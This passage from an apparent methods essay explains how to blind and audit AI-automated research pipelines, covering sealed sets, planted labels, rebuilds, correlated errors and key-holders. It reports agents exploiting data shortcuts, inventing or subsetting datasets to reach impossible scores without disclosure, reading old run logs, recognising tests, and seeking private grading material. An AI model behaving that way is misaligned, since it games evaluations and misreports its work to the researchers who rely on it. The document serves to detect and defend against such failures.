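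On average, hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20, and the lists made with and without names contained the same number of targets of approved drugs. Each cancer had only one run of each kind, so some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. Comparing two runs that both show the names would show how much the results vary anyway. In a similar test on shares in about 500 companies, repeated five times, an average of 7 of the top 20 changed. Some companies moved in the same direction in most repetitions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

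Replacing a name with a code fails when the remaining values identify the item. Cuccarese notes that a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer is nearly enough to identify KRAS, and recommends rounding, rescaling or dropping such values. Claude may have recognised the gene. One of its justifications for the coded version mentions mutations in the "GTPase domain", which fits KRAS but isn't among the seven features that Cuccarese lists.

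Code names such as "Method 7" for DPO and "Benchmark C" for GSM8K are useful when an agent in an automated pipeline compares finished results. But they can't hide a method from the agent that has to program it, or a famous test question from the model that has to answer it.

### Shortcuts that also work on the sealed set

A sealed test set can mislead if it shares a flaw with the data used in the search, even if the test questions are new to the model and no scores have leaked. Wen and colleagues had this problem with the mathematics and coding data they had prepared for their weak-to-strong study.

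In the coding task, a model had to judge whether a program was correct. Wen and colleagues collected programs from many language models and balanced correct and incorrect ones at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty did not predict correctness. The agents found a way to group the programs by the model that had written them, and worked out which groups were more often correct. Some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. In the mathematics task, the agents used the trick described earlier of taking the most common answer.

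These tricks also worked on the test data meant to differ from the training data. The code test used harder questions from the same collection. The mathematics test used questions from a different competition, but the most common answer to a new question is still usually right.

A physicist would call this a systematic error. Like the sag in the muon detectors, it survives both blinding and extra data:

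measured score = true performance + effect of the shortcut + chance error

A larger test set reduces only the last term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weak teacher gets 60% of the mathematics questions right and the fully supervised model gets 80%. A method that only chooses the most common answer gets 78%, so its PGR is 0.90. On 5,000 sealed questions built in the same way, its PGR would again be 0.90, give or take about 0.1. On a new set where the most common answer was right only 50% of the time, its PGR would be −0.50.

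Whether a trick counts as a shortcut depends on the claim. Taking the most common answer to a mathematics problem and running a program to test it are both sensible, but they count as shortcuts here because Wen and colleagues wanted a method for supervising a model in areas where neither is possible.

Researchers can check for shortcuts before the search starts by training a simple model only on features that should not matter, such as the length and style of each solution. If this model does better than chance, the data contain a shortcut. The check finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone thought to look for, and none of the researchers in the Anthropic study had predicted what their agents would do.

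The sealed set should therefore contain different items, draw its questions from other sources, and have its answers produced and labelled in other ways. Wen and colleagues recommend using several domains during the search and testing the resulting ideas on entirely new datasets.

### How physicists plant false signals

A sealed test set gives a score, but nobody knows beforehand what that score should be. A planted answer is known in advance because the key-holder secretly puts a known effect, limit or absence of effect into the material, then checks whether the pipeline reports it correctly.

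Physicists have planted false material both to hide results and to test their analysts. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) did so to hide a result. SNO used 1,000 tonnes of heavy water to detect neutrinos from the Sun. Some of these neutrinos break up a nucleus in the water and free a neutron, and the number of freed neutrons shows how many neutrinos of all types are arriving. Theorists had already predicted that total, and knowing the prediction could have biased the analysts toward it.

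For the results it published in 2003, SNO altered the neutron count in both directions. It held back an unknown share of the data, less than 30%, and left in an unknown number of neutrons that cosmic rays had knocked loose. The analysts would normally have removed these neutrons, which looked the same in the detector as the ones they wanted to count. SNO also changed the assumed probability of the reaction by a secret factor. An analyst whose total was close to the prediction therefore couldn't tell whether the true total was close to it too.

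A key-holder can spoil a test score in a similar way by flipping a secret share f of the labels at random. If the labels are yes or no, a model with true accuracy a will score

displayed accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − 2f)

With 20% of the labels flipped, true accuracies of 70% and 90% appear as 62% and 74%. The better model still scores higher, so flipping labels does no more than a hidden offset to reduce the bias of a search. But it does create a ceiling, because a perfect model would disagree with every flipped label and score 80%. A reported accuracy well above 80% must therefore be wrong.

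LIGO looks for gravitational waves by measuring tiny movements of mirrors, and it has planted false signals to test its analysts. In September 2010, a small group secretly moved the mirrors as a wave from two colliding black holes or neutron stars would have. The analysts noticed the signal within minutes, spent about six months checking it, and drafted a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, the collaboration opened an envelope and learned that the signal was false. Analysts also saw a signal planted in 2007, but judged it too weak to announce.

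The analysts knew injections might happen, but not when. Because the false signal entered through the detectors, it tested every step from the raw data to the draft paper. This took a lot of resources, and it left people unsure about real signals. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, members immediately asked whether it was another injection.

This problem could be worse in an automated pipeline. If agents share their findings, as those in Anthropic's study did, one agent may report a planted effect and the others may build on it. The key-holder then needs to remove the planted result and everything that depends on it from the shared record before the real search continues.

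### A ceiling on honest accuracy

Luo and colleagues used flipped labels to test Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They flipped either 20% or 30% of the labels in a set of 35,000 examples of their shape puzzle. In half of the runs they flipped labels only in the validation and test sets, and in the other half they also flipped them in the training set. They didn't tell the systems about the flips, but said that the best previous accuracy was 80% (with 20% flipped) or 70% (with 30% flipped), which was the highest accuracy the flipped labels allowed. A system that used the data as given could beat that record only slightly, by luck.

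Luo and colleagues ran each system 20 times. The AI Scientist v2 stayed at or below the ceiling in 15 runs, usually within a point or two of it. One run exceeded the ceiling with 80.3%, which isn't suspicious in itself. Of the other four, three reported 100% and one reported 97.5%. With 10,000 test examples, chance moves a score by about half a point, so these four results were impossible on the data provided. The researchers had been looking for signs that the system was training on test data, and found none. In all five runs that exceeded the ceiling, it had used a small part of the dataset or made up a new one. The finished papers sometimes failed to mention this, which is a matter for the audit.

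Agent Laboratory did the same thing in two runs, and the ceiling was much less useful for catching it. In one run, the system tested on only part of the data and reported 71% where the ceiling was 70%, which could easily be luck on a small sample. In the other, it made up a dataset and reported 66%, below the ceiling. The researchers found the problem by reading the code and logs. A ceiling exposes only faults that push the score above it, so a score below the ceiling doesn't show that the pipeline used the right data.

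Agent Laboratory often did no better than guessing, which a ceiling can't detect either. A planted effect can, because a pipeline that guesses will miss it. For example, the key-holder could include a change already known to add three points among the changes a pipeline has to evaluate. Planting a change with no effect tests for the opposite mistake, reporting an effect that doesn't exist. Gunsilius and colleagues ran this kind of test with simulated data, and coding agents reported significant results far more often than 5% of the time.

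The flips have to be random, because a model could learn a pattern in the wrong labels and beat the ceiling without cheating. They also work best on data whose labels can't be checked by reading. With ordinary film reviews, a capable model would detect that a fifth of the labels were obviously wrong. The scoring plan should specify in advance that a pipeline that reports the bad labels and stops has behaved well.

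### Whole worlds with hidden rules

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has planted sets of natural laws in five simulated worlds, which cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026, *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*). Each world has about five rules that differ from those on Earth, so remembering textbook science doesn't help. An AI system called Albert gets three to six simulated instruments, runs experiments for up to 24 hours and then submits a theory. AI graders count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people have checked many of the counts.

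With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found two of the chemistry rules and all of the causal ones. In the other three worlds, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Both models are now out of date, so ARIA's method of scoring the theories is of more lasting interest than these results.

A theory loses no points for false rules. As Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge, a model that finds three true rules and invents two gets the same score as one that finds only the three true rules. This is a serious omission for a research pipeline, because the invented rules would mislead people. The key-holder should report both the share of hidden rules that the pipeline found and the share of its claims that were true. If there were five hidden rules in this example, both models found 60% of them, but only 60% of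 the first model's claims were true, compared with all of the second's.

ARIA also runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run. A model that solves a world in half of its runs would then be credited with solving it seven times out of eight. Counting the best run is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do at its best, but the key-holder has to count every run to estimate how often a pipeline's reports are right.

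In early tests, some agents looked for logs of previous runs and tried to use them instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are good evidence, but it made the runs no longer independent. They now isolate the runs, and they don't publish the details of the worlds in case future models train on them. ARIA also worries that worlds built with help from AI models may suit those models. A key-holder can reduce that risk by having the rules written by people, or by a model from a different developer than that of the model under test.

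### Whether a pipeline can recognise a planted case

Planted cases are useful only if the pipeline processes them like real ones. LIGO's analysts couldn't tell a planted signal from a real gravitational wave because both moved the same mirrors. A language model, however, may detect that a task looks artificial and work more carefully or honestly than usual.

Some evidence suggests that current models react to being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, investigators found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reveals little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. The audit covered general behaviour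 rather than research, so 43% is not an estimate of the share of planted cases a pipeline would recognise, but it is worth checking whether a pipeline recognises them.

Researchers can check whether the model recognizes planted tasks by giving a separate copy of it a mixture of planted and real tasks, with the same files the pipeline would get, and asking which are which. If it judges 40 tasks and gets 26 or more right, it can probably tell them apart, since guessing would do that well only about 4% of the time. A score near chance is weaker evidence that it can't, because the pipeline may notice something while working that isn't obvious from the files.

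An altered real task is usually more convincing than an invented one. The key-holder can take a job from the pipeline's normal queue and secretly swap in shuffled labels, or a training method with a known effect, leaving the file names, instructions and budget unchanged. Invented worlds like ARIA's are easy to spot, and are better suited to measuring ability than to checking everyday honesty.

Kirgis and colleagues instead told their agents about the evaluation and its criteria. They argue that hiding a test from capable models is becoming infeasible, and that being open allowed them to explain exactly what they wanted. This approach suits tests of the best an agent can do. To measure how a pipeline usually behaves, it is better to adopt LIGO's compromise and tell the pipeline that some tasks contain planted answers, but not which ones. If this makes the pipeline more careful with every task,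 that is a benefit.

### How many planted cases are enough

A few planted cases can expose a pipeline that often goes wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported an impossible score in 4 of 20 runs. If its true rate of such errors is 20%, five planted cases would reveal the fault about two times out of three, and ten would about nine times out of ten.

Estimating the failure rate takes many more runs. With 4 failures in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 44%. Narrowing it to 15% to 25% would take about 250 runs.

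Showing that a pipeline is reliable is also expensive, because a clean record on a few cases proves little. If none of n independent cases fails, the highest error rate that remains plausible, with 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 20 cases without a failure, the true error rate could still be 14%. The table shows how many cases it takes to rule out error rates above a chosen limit.

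| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed if none fails | Cases needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

The difference between 14% and 5% matters because most ideas that a pipeline tries don't work. Suppose that 10% of them do, and that the pipeline detects 80% of those. The share of its reported successes that are real is

share real = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × false-report rate)

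If the pipeline reports an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none, 64% of its reported successes are real, but if that rate is 14%, only 39% are. Estimating the false-report rate requires planted cases with no effect, and estimating the detection rate requires planted cases with an effect, so each kind needs its own count.

If each full search cost $18,000, as Anthropic's did, 59 of them would cost more than $1 million. Most planted cases therefore have to be small, such as a single comparison between two trained models, with perhaps one or two LIGO-style cases to test the entire process. The cases should also differ from one another. Running one planted dataset 59 times shows how reliably the pipeline handles that dataset, but a pipeline that never reports a false result on shuffled labels may still report one when a baseline is faulty. The estimate applies only to the pipeline tested,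 so the key-holder has to restart the count when a new model is added.

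## Repeating the work at a bearable cost and keeping the repeats independent

Planted answers show how often a pipeline goes wrong, but to check a particular result, someone has to repeat some of the work. When seven groups analysed the muon data, the repeats took physicists' time but required no new data. In machine learning, most repeats require training models again, so the person responsible has to decide how much of the work is worth repeating.

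### Four kinds of repeat and their prices

The 800-hour search by Wen and colleagues gives a realistic price of about $22 an hour, including computing and model usage. The table uses that rate to estimate the cost of four kinds of repeat, allowing two hours for each training run. The hours for re-reading and rebuilding are guesses, including the four hours allowed for programming each rebuild.

| Repeat | Hours | Price | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
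|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading the logs and code | 5 | $110 | Selective reporting, invented or swapped data | Luck |
| Training again with ten new seeds | 20 | $440 | Lucky seeds | Bugs in the program |
| Five rebuilds from a short description | 30 | $660 | Bugs, undocumented choices, fitting to the validation set | Shortcuts in the data |
| A full rival search | 800 | $17,600 | Conclusions that depended on the first search's path | Flaws in shared data, scoring or models |

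The first three together cost about $1,200, or 7% of the search, so teams running a search of this size have no good reason to skip them. Some methods cost more to repeat. One of the best in the Anthropic study, with a PGR of 0.93, trained the model from 16 different seeds and combined the answers. Ten repeats of that method could take 320 hours and cost about $7,000.

Re-reading works much better with the full record than with the finished paper. Luo and colleagues found that AI auditors identified all four faults studied more accurately when they had the logs and code. The auditor should also be a different model from the one that did the work. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the share of faults caught by the model that had written the code was 46.9 percentage points lower than the share caught by the study's own auditor. But even a perfect auditor can't tell from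 the logs that a result came from a lucky random seed.

Repeating an experiment with new random seeds can show that an apparent improvement doesn't hold up. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for better ways to train one model on data held at many separate sites. On one task, the winning configuration lost its advantage when the researchers tried other seeds. On another, the winning configuration was slightly below the baseline after five seeds.

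*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) gives a procedure for avoiding this. The system first runs an unchanged baseline with several seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance. After the search, it reruns the top few candidates on seeds the search did not use, and credits a gain only if it clearly exceeds this variation. To save money, it starts with one new seed and adds a second only if the first is inconclusive.

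Rebuilding means writing a new program for the same idea. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, tested whether an idea's score depends on who programs it. They froze written descriptions of ideas for 31 classification tasks, had agents program each idea several times, and compared the selected program with fresh ones. The selected programs scored 0.38 points higher with one type of agent and 0.45 with another. The second figure depends heavily on one task. Among programs that followed their descriptions faithfully, the advantage was 0.33 points with that task and 0.01 without it.

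A tight budget forces a choice between new programs and new seeds. Suppose scores vary between programs with variance P and between seeds with variance S. The average over m programs, each trained with k seeds, then has variance

variance of the average = (P + S/k) / m

Under a fixed budget, a second seed for each program is worth buying only if

cost of writing a program / cost of a training run > 2P/S

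In the data from *The Implementation Lottery*, the break-even ratio was about 13 or 9.5, depending on the agent. In this simple model, that would mean programs contributed about five or six times as much variance as seeds. At the table's prices, a program costs twice as much as a training run, so five new programs with one seed each are better value than one program with many seeds.

A full rival search shows whether the pipeline can find a comparable method again, whereas a rebuild shows only whether the original method works. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four complete searches on each of six scientific benchmarks, all with Claude Opus 4.6. On four benchmarks the improvements were nearly the same each time, and on a fifth they were always close to zero. On the sixth, PFDelta, they were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, so the first two searches alone would have made the pipeline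 look very reliable.

For comparing two pipelines, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives the number of runs that each one needs:

n = 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (difference to detect)²

The four PFDelta results have a standard deviation of 19.6 points. Rearranging the earlier formula for the smallest detectable difference shows that each pipeline would need about 60 searches to detect a 10-point difference. At Anthropic's price, that would cost more than $1 million per pipeline. Rival searches can therefore expose an unreliable pipeline, but few people can afford enough of them to rank two good ones.

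### Rebuilding a result from 32 tokens

Bertran, Roth and Wu used rebuilding to test for overfitting. On each of the eight datasets from their one-bit experiment, an agent that could see full validation scores searched for good models. A second agent read its logs and best program and compressed the method into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent received that description, the training data and some starter code, but could not see the original program, the validation set or any score. It was told not to try many random seeds.

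The reasoning is that a short description can tell an expert how to carry out a good method but has no room for the quirks of 5,000 particular examples. For a film-review classifier, the 64-token description named a standard pretrained model and gave settings such as the learning rate and batch size. A competent agent needs little more, and nothing in the description refers to any particular review.

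The researchers saved the model each time the search reached a new best, which gave 41 checkpoints. They counted a rebuild as a match unless the original's validation result was more than 5% better. With a limit of 32 tokens, 38 of the 41 rebuilds matched. The three failures were all on photographs, two on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. Raising the limit to 64 tokens also gave 38 matches.

The descriptions did convey the method. On six datasets, agents given a blank description did about as well as the search's first model and never came close to its later ones. In a language-modelling task with about 30 non-default settings, results held up with descriptions as short as 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, which was too few to include the batch size and other settings.

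In the stress test described earlier, Bertran, Roth and Wu allowed descriptions of 128 tokens. All 38 overfitted checkpoints were flagged because they failed to reproduce, as were 6 of the 64 others.

That is an impressive result for such a simple test, but the overfitting was extreme because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The 5% tolerance is too wide to catch milder cases. If the original scored 94%, a rebuild could score 89.5% and still match, so a score that a lucky seed had raised by a point or two would pass. Catching that takes several rebuilds and a narrower tolerance, which the key-holder should base on the measured variation between seeds.

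False alarms would also make up a larger share of alarms in ordinary use than in the stress test. More than a third of the checkpoints in the test were overfitted, so 38 of the 44 alarms were correct. If only 5% of a pipeline's results were overfitted, the same error rates would make 36% of alarms correct. A failed rebuild should therefore lead to an investigation, not automatic rejection.

The test provides almost no formal guarantee. With 100,000 possible tokens, counting all possible 32-token descriptions, as the one-bit scheme counts possible replies, gives a margin of nearly 20 percentage points for 5,000 examples. That margin also applies only to the rebuilt model, not the original.

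Shortcuts survive rebuilding too. "Choose the most common answer" takes five words, and works as well for the second agent as for the first.

Some rebuilds fail only because the description left something out. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, agents tried to reproduce a published survey analysis. Many of their misses came from four data-preparation choices that were described in neither the paper nor its supplement. One was how to treat 999,996, the code for a missing answer about income. The agents made different reasonable guesses, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents. The original study's archived program shows how all four choices were made, so it makes sense to lock it away during a rebuild and open it if the rebuild fails.

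### Training runs too large to repeat

All the training runs in the rebuild test lasted ten minutes or less on no more than eight graphics chips. A company that has used its largest computing cluster for three months to train one model is unlikely to spend another three months checking it. With only one run, the company can't measure how much the result would vary with the random seed, so it can't tell a small improvement from luck.

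Smaller runs can partly replace a missing full-scale repeat. A version that needs a hundredth of the computing can run ten times for a tenth of the price of one full run. Smaller runs use much of the same code, so they can catch many bugs. They also show how much results vary between seeds at that size, and whether another team can rebuild the method from its description.

They are much worse at predicting the size, or even the direction, of an effect at full scale. In the earlier examples, SimPO went from last place to first on a larger model, and one of the Anthropic agents' ideas gained only half a point on a production model. A failure at small scale can be equally misleading. Wen and colleagues found that ideas using reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, but suspect these ideas might work on more capable ones.

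The best use of small runs is to make a prediction that the large run can refute. Researchers train at three or more sizes, extend the trend, and record the range they expect for the large run's result before it starts. A result inside the range supports the claim, though less strongly than a true repeat. If the effect changes direction between the small sizes, there is no trend to extend, so researchers can't use the small runs to check the large one.

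Once the large model exists, rival teams can repeat the scoring and analysis without training it again, much as the muon groups analysed one set of decays. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that an AI agent's analysis of a social or medical dataset took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Miao and colleagues propose collecting many such analyses and reporting the m-value, the probability that a different reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. At that price, forty analyses would cost about $67.

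### Twenty-nine teams and one football dataset

Repeats provide separate evidence only if they don't share the same mistakes. An experiment with human researchers shows how far separate teams can differ. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015, *Many Hands Make Tight Work*) gave 29 teams the same records from four football leagues and asked whether referees were more likely to show red cards to players with dark skin than to those with light skin.

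Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In the median analysis, dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely as light-skinned players to receive a red card, but estimates ranged from a slight effect in the opposite direction to a very strong one. Any one of the 29 analyses could have been published on its own.

The organisers kept the teams partly blind by showing each team the others' methods without their results after the first round. Teams commented on these methods and could revise their own analyses before anyone shared results, so nobody could favour a method because of its result. The discussion produced no agreement on a single best method, although most team leaders concluded that the correlation was real.

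Even these teams were not fully independent. All 29 used the same records and skin-colour ratings, so any error in those would have affected them all. Their disagreement was useful because it showed how much the answer depended on legitimate choices.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a similar experiment with AI agents, using the football records and two other datasets. Four language models, each with five sets of instructions, produced 4,946 analyses. The agents disagreed widely, although the researchers had specified the quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, and those that passed still often reached opposite conclusions.

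AI repeats vary, but that doesn't make them independent. In pilot runs, some agents recalled the published football results instead of analysing the data. If ten agents remember the same paper, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that paper. The researchers also warn that AI analysts may share blind spots because of their training data.

Instructions can move many runs in the same direction. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu compared agents told that the hypothesis was probably false with agents told to find the strongest possible evidence for it. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Merely telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made little difference.

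Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough to make agents' results differ. Agents with opposing beliefs about immigration reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with those beliefs. The agents' results still differed after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and moved further apart with each round. The long search may explain why belief mattered more here than in the other study.

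Reviewers who saw only a summary of each final analysis would not have noticed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and a majority of a three-person panel of human experts agreed in 78% of the cases they checked.

### How parallel agents converge

Agents that are free to choose their own topic tend to choose the same one. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. The agents in one team each received a different broad research direction, and those in the other received none. The researchers sorted every idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models, and measured the variety with Shannon entropy:

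H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is 3.2 bits when nine agents each work on a different family, and 0.9 bits when six work on one family and three on another.

Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families of ideas, particularly self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Agents given directions kept more variety, improved faster and reached a higher PGR. Asking Claude for a large pool of specific ideas in advance did not solve the problem, because that pool also leaned heavily toward self-training.

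Giving agents different directions broadens the search but doesn't remove the errors they share. All nine agents used the same language model, helper programs, baseline code and scoring server, and they shared findings and code through the forum. If one agent's program accidentally trains on some of the examples it later uses for checking, every agent that builds on that program inherits the mistake, and one bug then produces several apparent successes.

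The forum can also produce agreement that no evidence supports. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents repeated a finance study in which many human teams had analysed the same data and reached different answers. The agents' answers also differed, and peer review by other agents did not remove the differences. Where answers converged, the agents seemed to be imitating example papers rather than responding to the reviews.

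Removing the forum altogether would slow the search. Wen and colleagues got the best results when they copied every finding into each agent's sandbox. A compromise is to let agents share findings within a team but not between teams. Three teams of three would cost the same $18,000 as one team of nine, and an idea that two teams found separately would be much better supported. Each team would probably make less progress, with only a third of the findings to build on.

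### Counting effective repeats

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much shared errors reduce the value of repeats. Suppose n runs have errors of the same typical size s, and the errors of any two runs have correlation r. The variance of their average is

variance = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

Independent runs would give s²/n. The number of independent runs that would give the same variance is therefore

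effective runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With nine runs and a correlation r of 0.5, the effective number of independent runs is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8, so about $160,000 would buy the equivalent of fewer than two independent searches. More runs would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71 between the scores of 13 AI judges on three datasets. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not have raised that above about 2.6. The best single model did at least as well as the panel.

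The figure is higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared predictions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones may be no more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. When two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors were also more similar between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even ones from different companies.

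Using different model families still helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-labelled product data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table shows what these values and Spiro's would mean for repeated runs.

| Error correlation | 2 runs | 3 runs | 9 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (different families) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
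| 0.53 (same family) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.77 (forecasting) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

By these figures, three runs with models from different families are worth slightly more than nine from the same family, at a third of the cost.

The formula gives the variance of the average directly only if all the runs have equal error variances (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026). Adding a poor pipeline to a good one can make the average worse. The correlations above come from judging and forecasting, and they may be different for entire research projects.

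The key-holder can measure how correlated the pipelines' errors are by giving them all the same planted cases and comparing their mistakes. With 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.1, which is precise enough to show whether a second pipeline is nearly a copy of the first.

### Making the repeats more independent

The model family is the easiest thing to change between repeats. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running any AI data analysis many times, with models from at least two providers. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

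The rival team should also write its own code, because reusing the first team's data loader or training program would carry over any bugs in them. If possible, it should write its own version of the scoring code too, which the key-holder can check against the official one on a few models. Someone should review the written task as well, because separate programmers tend to misread an unclear instruction in the same way.

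New data help with errors that changing the model can't fix, such as shortcuts in the data that any pipeline can learn. At least one rival run should therefore use questions from another source. The researchers should expect its score to differ even if no run contains an error, because the questions are different.

Changing the instructions is easy, but in SynthAVE, a new prompt for the same model family added little compared with a new family. It can help to assign agents different methods or starting points, but the instructions should not include which result to expect, given what Miao and colleagues found.

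To stop rival teams from working toward one another's scores, the key-holder can give each team a different secret offset and later give them all a common one, as the muon groups did. Klein and Roodman recommend the same arrangement for groups using KTeV's method.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rebuilds have true PGRs of 0.72 and 0.58. The key-holder subtracts 0.30 from the first team's scores and adds 0.15 to the second's, so the teams see 0.42 and 0.73. Neither team can tell from these numbers which method did better, or whether its own result matches the published one. Once both teams have frozen their work, the key-holder instead subtracts 0.25 from both true PGRs, so the teams see 0.47 and 0.33. They can then look for the cause of the 0.14 difference without knowing which result is closer to the published value.

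As with any hidden offset, the teams must not be able to score the weak teacher's own predictions, because doing so would reveal the offset. Withholding all scores until the end is simpler and safer if a team can work without them, as the teams in the rebuild test did.

Another arrangement splits the measurement so that no team can calculate the answer alone. In the Brookhaven muon experiment, one group measured the frequency and another the magnetic field, each with its own secret offset. They combined their results only after both had finished. A PGR measurement could be split the same way, with one team scoring the new method and another scoring the weak teacher and the fully supervised model.

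This would also expose an error that ordinary repeats miss. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, the fully supervised model 80% and the new method 75%, for a PGR of 0.75. If better training would have raised the fully supervised model to 82%, the correct PGR is 0.68. Every rival run that reuses the 80% reference score will overstate its PGR, even if the team works carefully.

### What dependent repeats still catch

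Repeats are still worth paying for even though nine runs can count as fewer than two, because the formula combines errors that all the runs share with errors that belong to one run. Repeats can't reduce the shared errors, but they work well on errors in single runs, which include lucky seeds and many coding slips. A new seed gives a new random draw even if the model, program and data stay the same.

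Software engineers have studied this for decades. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that 27 people, working separately, had written to the same specification. The programs decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would have. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using many models and three programming languages. The researchers used a million inputs to test the 48 programs that passed an entrance check.

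At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Changing the model or the programming language did not prevent them.

Combining the programs still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 131, about two-thirds fewer. In 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, the vote never failed. If the programs' errors had been independent, a typical vote of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million, so the shared mistakes removed most of the theoretical benefit.

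A few repeats are therefore worth running even with the same model, as long as researchers don't read too much into agreement. A disagreement larger than chance would explain is worth investigating however similar the agents are, but two rebuilds that agree may both contain the same mistake. In Kohli's experiment, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and those shared answers were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers from independent judges of the same ability would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

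## Deciding who holds the key

In 1985, physicists at the University of California, Irvine, tested Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. They measured how strongly nearby masses twisted a hanging balance, with a pair of 7.3-kilogram masses 105 centimetres away and a 43-gram mass 5 centimetres away. They chose these masses and distances so that, if Newton was right, moving the masses to opposite positions would hardly change the twist.

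Klein and Roodman write that the group wanted to detect a departure from Newton's law as small as one part in 10,000. But it knew the 43-gram mass only to within 1%, which was 100 times too coarse to show whether the law had held. Someone outside the collaboration knew the exact mass, and the group used that figure only after it had finished its analysis and was ready to report. The physicists wanted to prevent a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer began to look right. They later improved the analysis but still published the earlier result.

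Any member of the group could presumably have weighed the mass. The arrangement, like the muon groups' secret phrases, depended on the physicists wanting to be blinded, and the key-holder for an automated pipeline can't rely on that.

### Requirements for a key-holder

The Irvine outsider apparently had no stake in whether Newton's law passed. A key-holder who does have a stake can bias a result without tampering with the key, for example by excusing a crashed run that should have counted as a failure, or by hinting that a candidate is nearly good enough.

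The pipeline must also have no route to the key, including through other people and old files. Klein and Roodman describe Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by tapping its hoof. Critics who suspected the trainer of signalling sent him out of the room, but Hans still usually got the sum right. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst arranged a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and Hans failed. The onlookers had been giving the answer away without realising it. Information about the key might similarly reach a pipeline through a backup of the labels, a log from an earlier run or a colleague's message about how the test is going. Telling the pipeline not to look at the key is not enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation sought private grading material and, by OpenAI's account, obtained some of it.

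The Irvine outsider answered only once. A key-holder who answers more often needs limits on how many answers they give and how much each one reveals, like the query budgets described earlier.

If the key-holder gives more than one answer, it also needs a complete log, because a query budget can't be enforced if some queries go unrecorded. The log should include failed submissions and every time a person opened the key. Wen and colleagues stored their important logs outside the agents' sandboxes so that the agents could not delete them by accident.

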